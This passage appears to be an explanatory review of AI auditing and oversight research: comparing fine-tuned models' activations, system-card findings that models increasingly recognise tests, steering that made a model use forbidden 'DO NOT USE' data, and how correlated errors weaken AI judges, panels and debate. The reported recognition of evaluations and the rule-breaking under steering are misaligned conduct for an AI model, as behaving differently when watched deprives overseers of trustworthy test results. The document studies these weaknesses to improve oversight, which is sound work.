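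To avoid judging such hints themselves, the researchers had an AI agent built on GPT-5 guess the purpose of the fine-tuning and another model grade the guess from 1 to 5. They tested 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Compared with agents that could only chat with the two models, agents with the ADL results did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The second ratio is so large mostly because the chat-only agents rarely found any details.

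### Why model organisms may be easier than real cases

The ADL paper presents these results partly as a warning about model organisms. In a typical organism, all the training examples share one topic, so the model can reduce its loss by favoring that topic whatever the input. ADL detects this constant bias. When the researchers removed it, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, which suggests overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behavior less well.

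Kocher and colleagues used such mixtures to compare the two methods on Qwen models with 1.7 billion weights. The models had been trained on text containing false facts about baking, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, *Diff Mining* found a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL, and agents given its tokens made better guesses. This is probably because ADL depends on a strong signal, while *Diff Mining* can also use changes in very improbable tokens.

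The comparison covered only one topic and used ADL's logit lens without steering. Even the most diluted mixture was still one-third about baking, whereas a company's post-training covers thousands of topics. Unexpectedly, mixing in ordinary text often raised the logits of pornographic words, perhaps because the web text contained them or because the mixing undid earlier training that had suppressed them.

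The experiments on answers also suggest that real revisions are harder to audit than model organisms. Kempf and colleagues' hypotheses averaged over 87% accuracy for the model organisms, but only 63% or 72%, depending on the method, for the two Gemini versions.

Some real changes are easy to interpret, though. For a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model, the top tokens in *Diff Mining* included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay".

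### Describing activation differences in sentences

*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) produce sentences, which can express relations that a list of tokens or features can't, such as "hints at a word but refuses to name it". One part, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt vector resembles the original, so nobody has to label what any activation means.

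In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. NLAs are trained only on the activations of a single model, so the researchers first checked that NLAs could describe activations that had been added and subtracted. They combined activations as in the analogy "king − man + woman", and 80% to 87% of the descriptions, depending on the model, contained the expected word.

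They then tested models that conceal a secret word, with 20 words for each of four original models. The prompts had nothing to do with the secret, yet the word appeared in the descriptions of most of the models. The signal was strongest in the system prompt and chat template, before the user's question, so an auditor could find it before the model has written anything. Loos and Eberle also found in their cache experiments that fine-tuned behavior depended heavily on these positions. The word "book" was a false lead, since it appeared in the NLAs' descriptions of almost every model, whatever its secret.

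On emergent misalignment, NLAs did worse than ADL and an *activation oracle*, a language model trained on labeled examples to answer questions about activations. For each method, an agent read the results and guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning. A fourth agent had no such results but could send five prompts to both models. The table shows the average grades on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Five prompts only |
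|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

Blasi Núñez and colleagues blame the format of the descriptions, which usually open with a label such as "Blog-style article tone". The agent took this recurring label for the main finding and overlooked the misbehavior, which only some descriptions mentioned. The ranking is provisional because it rests on three fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model, with five runs each. But ADL also has the advantage of requiring no training.

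Further training on activation differences helped Qwen much more than Gemma. For words left out of this training, the share of descriptions naming the right one rose from 9% to 36% for Qwen, but only from 6% to 10% for Gemma. A bigger obstacle for real audits is that NLAs don't always transfer to heavily retrained models. An NLA made for Qwen2.5 worked well on lightly fine-tuned versions, but was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens.

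### Comparisons in real audits

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a comparison of this kind made before the model's release. Anthropic compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model, using a sparse autoencoder trained on a snapshot of the same model. For several sets of prompts, Anthropic ranked features by how much their average activation had risen between the two.

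Some of the prompts were *honeypots*, invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. A feature for fake or suspicious content rose most on these. Features for fictional content and machine-generated text also rose strongly on several of the misalignment tests. For the honeypots, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't have come from the model remarking in its answer that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal representation of such scenarios as artificial had grown stronger during training.

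A second method, *logit diff amplification*, exaggerates the difference between two models. It samples answers from the logits

amplified = new + α (new − old)

The value α controls how much to amplify the change from the old model to the new one, with α = 0 giving the new model itself. With α = 1, each logit moves as far beyond its new value as the new value is from the old, so a logit that rose from 1 to 2 becomes 3. Amplifying the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made the model say more often, and earlier, that it was being tested. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery. Amplification can help auditors spot a trend, but it doesn't show how often the real model behaves that way.

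Anthropic then steered Sonnet 4.5 against these features to check whether they affect its behavior. In one scenario, the model normally refused to train on user data marked "DO NOT USE". When Anthropic suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

Across many scenarios, suppressing such features made misbehavior more common, though never more common than in Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Tests may therefore make the model look better behaved than it would be in real use. But without steering, the four main features only weakly predicted whether an early snapshot would misbehave in a given trial.

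Anthropic had also noticed that the model mentioned being tested more and more often as training went on. The comparison showed that something similar was happening internally even when the model didn't mention it. People still had to pick out the important changes, because the lists of rising features included ones for colons in data files and for JavaScript code.

Auditors learned less from the same search on the next model. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that a feature for narrative storytelling rose on three tests of misbehavior, while features for harmful content fell. The model may have come to treat the scenarios as harmless stories, but Anthropic says the significance of these trends is unclear.

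The UK government's AI Security Institute spent eight days testing an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 and compared it with Sonnet 4.5. It found no sabotage of safety research by either model. When the models answered without reasoning first, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. Yet Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling whether a scenario was a test when the institute asked directly. A drop in such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model has become worse at recognizing tests. According to Anthropic, the released version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested somewhat more often than the snapshot did.

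## What can an overseer learn when several models agree or disagree?

People who supervise an AI system often can't check its answers themselves, because there are too many or because they lack the expertise. A common remedy is to have other models grade the answers, or answer the same questions, and to trust an answer more when the models agree. A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones.

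### How shared errors weaken a check

Suppose a model makes an error on 10% of tasks and a checking model misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent of the errors, 2% of tasks have an undetected error. But suppose half the tasks are hard. The first model errs on 20% of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, while the checker misses 30% of errors on hard tasks and 10% on easy ones. Averaged over all tasks, the rates are still 10% and 20%, but 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3% of tasks have an undetected error.

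Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes this as

P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(miss) + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the checker is weak on the same tasks as the model, and equals one percentage point here. Independence is thus a property of a pair, and a checker can be independent of one model but not of another. Ghanem suggests measuring it by dividing the checker's miss rate on the model's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone planted separately. In the example this is 30%/20% = 1.5, and 1 would mean independence. The problem is older than AI. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance allows.

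Majority votes have the same weakness. Suppose three judges choose between two answers and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and always err together, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, so the vote adds nothing. If they err independently, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Now suppose they are all right or all wrong together on a random half of the questions and err independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong 0.5 × 10.4% + 0.5 × 20% = 15.2% of the time.

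| Judges' errors | Majority wrong | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| One shared draw half the time | 15.2% | 13.7% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% |

The last column changes the most. A unanimous verdict is almost certainly right when the judges are independent, but only a little more reliable than one judge's opinion when they share half their draws.

A common summary is the *effective number of votes*,

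n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. In the table's middle row, ρ is 0.5 and three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones. However many judges join, the number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

This number describes how much averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose two panels of three judges answer four equally common types of question. On the first panel, all three judges are wrong on the first type, and a different single judge is wrong on each of the other types. On the second panel, no judge is wrong on the first type, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. On both panels, every judge is wrong half the time and any two judges' errors are uncorrelated, yet the majority is wrong 25% of the time on the first panel and 75% on the second.

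### Nine judges worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

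All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong more often, on 36.9% of items. Unanimous agreement was therefore useful evidence that a verdict was correct, but much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many votes as the panel of models. This comparison favors people because the answer key is the majority view of the same annotators, so a mistake most of them share counts as the right answer.

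Treating every vote as separate evidence can also make a comparison between two systems look too certain. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges based on five small open-weight models each voted on pairs of answers. Across many samples of 100 pairs from one category of questions, a test that treated the 1,000 votes in each sample as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair once found a significant difference in 52%.

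### Judges that favor similar models

Leaderboard developers often exclude the judge from the ranking because models tend to favor their own answers. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favor other models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once without options. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing a solution.

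Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%. Across all models, a judge's scores correlated with the models' similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation could arise because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was significant for all of them. Similarity therefore accounts for between 12% and 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained.

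A judge can misgrade other models even if it doesn't prefer familiar answers. Kim and colleagues show this in a simpler setup, using one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for grading the others. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60, including 5 of those 20, and repeats the judge's wrong answer on 9 more. Its score is 55 + 9 = 64, which is 4 points too high. A stronger model is right on 95, including 16 of the 20, and repeats the judge's wrong answer on 3. Its score is 79 + 3 = 82, which is 13 points too low.

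Kim and colleagues found this pattern in leaderboard data. Judges inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. The second error matters more for oversight, because the judge marks down right answers that it mistakes for wrong ones. Goel and colleagues' judges may also have overrated free-text answers containing mistakes they would have made themselves. Both projects compared existing models, so neither shows that making a judge less similar to the models it evaluates would remove the bias. Goel and colleagues say testing this would require a way to change a model's similarity to others without harming its abilities.

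### Learning from a weaker model

One model can supervise another by grading it or by labeling its training data. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a large model trained on a small model's labels becomes more accurate than the small one. Goel and colleagues suspected that this works better when the two models know different things. They paired four small models (1 to 3 billion weights) with three larger ones (7 to 9 billion) and trained each pair on 15 language tasks.

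On average, the larger models started at 75.1% accuracy and their supervisors were at 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the larger models to 82.5%. The larger models gained more when they had been less similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Most of this correlation arises because a larger model has more to gain from a supervisor far more accurate than itself. With the accuracy gap held fixed, the correlation was −0.35.

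To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on the true labels. On test questions that the supervisor got right and this better-trained version got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time. They attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some of it may be luck, since a second model trained on the true labels with another seed would probably also get some of these questions right. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the better-trained version got right, the student was right 72% of the time. Copying the supervisor can't explain those correct answers, but they fit the usual explanation that weak labels bring out abilities the larger model already has.

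### More capable models share more mistakes

Among the 130 models that Goel and colleagues compared, similarity as measured by CAPA rose with accuracy. This is a concern if differences between models are useful for oversight. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

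Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with five small open-weight judges on 400 pairs of answers. The three leading models averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors correlated at 0.56. The small models averaged 66%, with a correlation of 0.20.

A few mistakes in the answer key could produce much of this gap, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same pairs. If the key were wrong on 4% of pairs and three judges otherwise erred independently, each with a total error rate of 8%, their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.48. The paper tested for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels, which barely changed the correlation, but it used the small judges, whose many real errors hide the effect. It is therefore uncertain how much of the trend reflects shared blind spots until someone checks by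 hand the cases where the best models are all marked wrong.

### Forecasts that are wrong together

An overseer can check forecasts against what later happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025.

Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. The study therefore flagged the 154 questions on which all three models gave the actual outcome a probability above 95%. Leaving these out hardly changed the correlation, so leaked answers don't appear to be its source, although the check can miss outcomes that were in only one or two models' training data, or to which a model gave a lower probability despite having been trained on them.

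The study concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise. But part of the correlation arises only because the errors depend on the same outcomes, and that part can be large. Suppose two people pick every probability at random between 0 and 1, without consulting each other, and half the events happen. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The outcomes contribute a variance of 1/4 to both people's errors, and each person's guesses add 1/12. The correlation is

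(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

So two people with no views in common would score almost as high as the three models.

The same arithmetic undermines the study's comparison with human forecasters. Its range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people comes from a 2014 paper by other researchers, not from people's forecasts on the Metaculus questions. People who answered these questions would probably also have exceeded 0.3. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared bias, which averaging their forecasts does not remove.

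### Disagreement as a warning

A language model can be confident and wrong, in which case its own uncertainty gives no warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model to look for such errors. The first model answers a question. The second reads the question and the answer in a single run, without writing anything, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to each token of the answer. *Cross-model perplexity* measures how improbable the answer is to the second model:

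perplexity = exp(−average of log p(t))

where p(t) is the probability of the t-th token, given the question and the earlier tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10. *Cross-model entropy* ignores which tokens the first model chose and measures how unsure the second model is at each position:

entropy = average of −Σ p(v) log p(v)

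where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In one example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, so the perplexity is high and flags the answer.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs from seven models with up to 8 billion weights. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), TriviaQA (trivia, with or without a passage to consult) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5.

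| Benchmark | Better of the two cross-model scores | First model's own entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.727 (perplexity) | 0.595 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.743 (entropy) | 0.732 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.750 (perplexity) | 0.779 |
| GSM8K | 0.623 (perplexity) | 0.584 |

The second model helped a lot on MMLU, a little on GSM8K, and hardly or not at all on TriviaQA. Picking the better score for each benchmark also makes the method look better than it would in practice, because an overseer would have to choose one score in advance.

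If there is enough computation available, an overseer can do better by having the second model answer the question itself and checking whether the answers match. Among pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate, this method scored 0.898 on GSM8K, compared with 0.623 for perplexity. On MMLU the two were nearly equal, at 0.756 and 0.749. Perplexity takes far less computation, so it suits a first pass over many answers.

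Neither approach can flag an error that both models make. If the second model would also have answered "1942", it gives that token a high probability and the perplexity is low, just as it is for a right answer. With Llama-3-8B checking OLMo-7B on MMLU, perplexity was 154 times as high when only OLMo was wrong as when both models were right, while OLMo's own entropy hardly changed. With Qwen-7B checking Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to shared gaps in knowledge, since the two models were almost equally accurate. The wording of the answers may have contributed, because perplexity can also be high for a right answer in an unusual phrasing, and the AUROC for Mistral's perplexity on its own answers was even lower, at 0.30.

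Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. A second model gives the same wrong answer on 10 of those 20, and the right answer on 72 of the 80 questions that the first model gets right. The two models then disagree on 18 questions, and the first model is wrong on 10 of them (56%). They agree on the other 82, and 10 of those shared answers are wrong (12%). The overseer therefore has reason to check the disagreements first, but checking only those would miss half of the first model's errors.

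The best choice of second model depends on the task. On MMLU, models similar in size to the first but from different families worked as well as much stronger checkers. On TriviaQA, stronger checkers did better, presumably because the checker needs the fact that the first model lacks. No checker was less accurate than the model it checked, so the results provide little evidence about overseeing a model more capable than its checker. When a question has no agreed answer, disagreement may reveal a gap in the specification instead of an error.

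### When a panel helps

A panel can be worth few effective votes and still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to validate labels for online shopping. By the formula above, they were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel was more reliable than any single judge. Kohli's panel did not clearly beat its best judge on any dataset. It was right on 72.0% of the main set, compared with 71.8% for the best judge, and scored 6.5 points lower than the best judge on another set. But the nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main set, and an overseer without an answer key doesn't know which of them is best, so a vote still protects against picking a poor one.

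Models with different brand names don't reliably make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes did. Adding a second judge helped most when one model was reluctant to give verdicts and the other was decisive. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that leading models share few errors with small open-weight models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% with only 1.4 effective votes. More independence doesn't always make up for less accurate judges, so it is worth testing a panel on a sample with known answers before using it.

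If every model is wrong on a question, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicts. With so few cases, even a handful of errors in the answer key or the automatic grading would matter.

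Even when at least one model is right, someone still has to pick out the right answer. In Chen's results on a mix of benchmarks, the best model was right on 92.3% of questions, and at least one of 15 models was right on 96.7%. Picking a right answer whenever one was available would therefore gain 4.4 percentage points over the best model. Software trained to choose the best model for each question achieved almost none of that gain.

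### Debate, and whether models correct each other

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The debaters can be copies of one model, because the rules require them to disagree. The idea is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in a wrong answer may recognize it when an opponent points it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate improves judgments about little-known topics in science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. When a single model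 argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, people's accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic, but it studies a narrower task, in which the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it. It also cites earlier work in which debate did best among several oversight methods, though all of them became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

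Models can also debate to improve their own answers, without a separate judge. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that a simple majority vote does about as well. Results on mixing different models depend on the baseline. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares a mix of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B with the average of the two models, and reports gains of 6.4% and 8.2% for two debate methods. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compares mixed groups with the best single-model group, and finds that they mostly fail to beat it. These findings can both be right, since Kohli's panel also beat its average member but not its best.

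For a discussion to correct an error, one model must have the right answer and the others must adopt it. Carro and colleagues tracked this in panels of seven AI judges that read a debate and then discussed it. Some of the judges were instructed to hold a false belief. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels with a mix of models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

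Models can also debate without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. When told to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet models kept their initial choice in more than 92% of comparisons. These questions have no right answer, so keeping a position isn't a mistake. But the tone of such a discussion is better evidence of the instructions than of how far the models differ.

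An overseer who wants to use agreement as evidence should record each model's answer before that model sees the others'. If six of seven models agree independently and the seventh joins them after a discussion, it may have done so only because the other six agreed.
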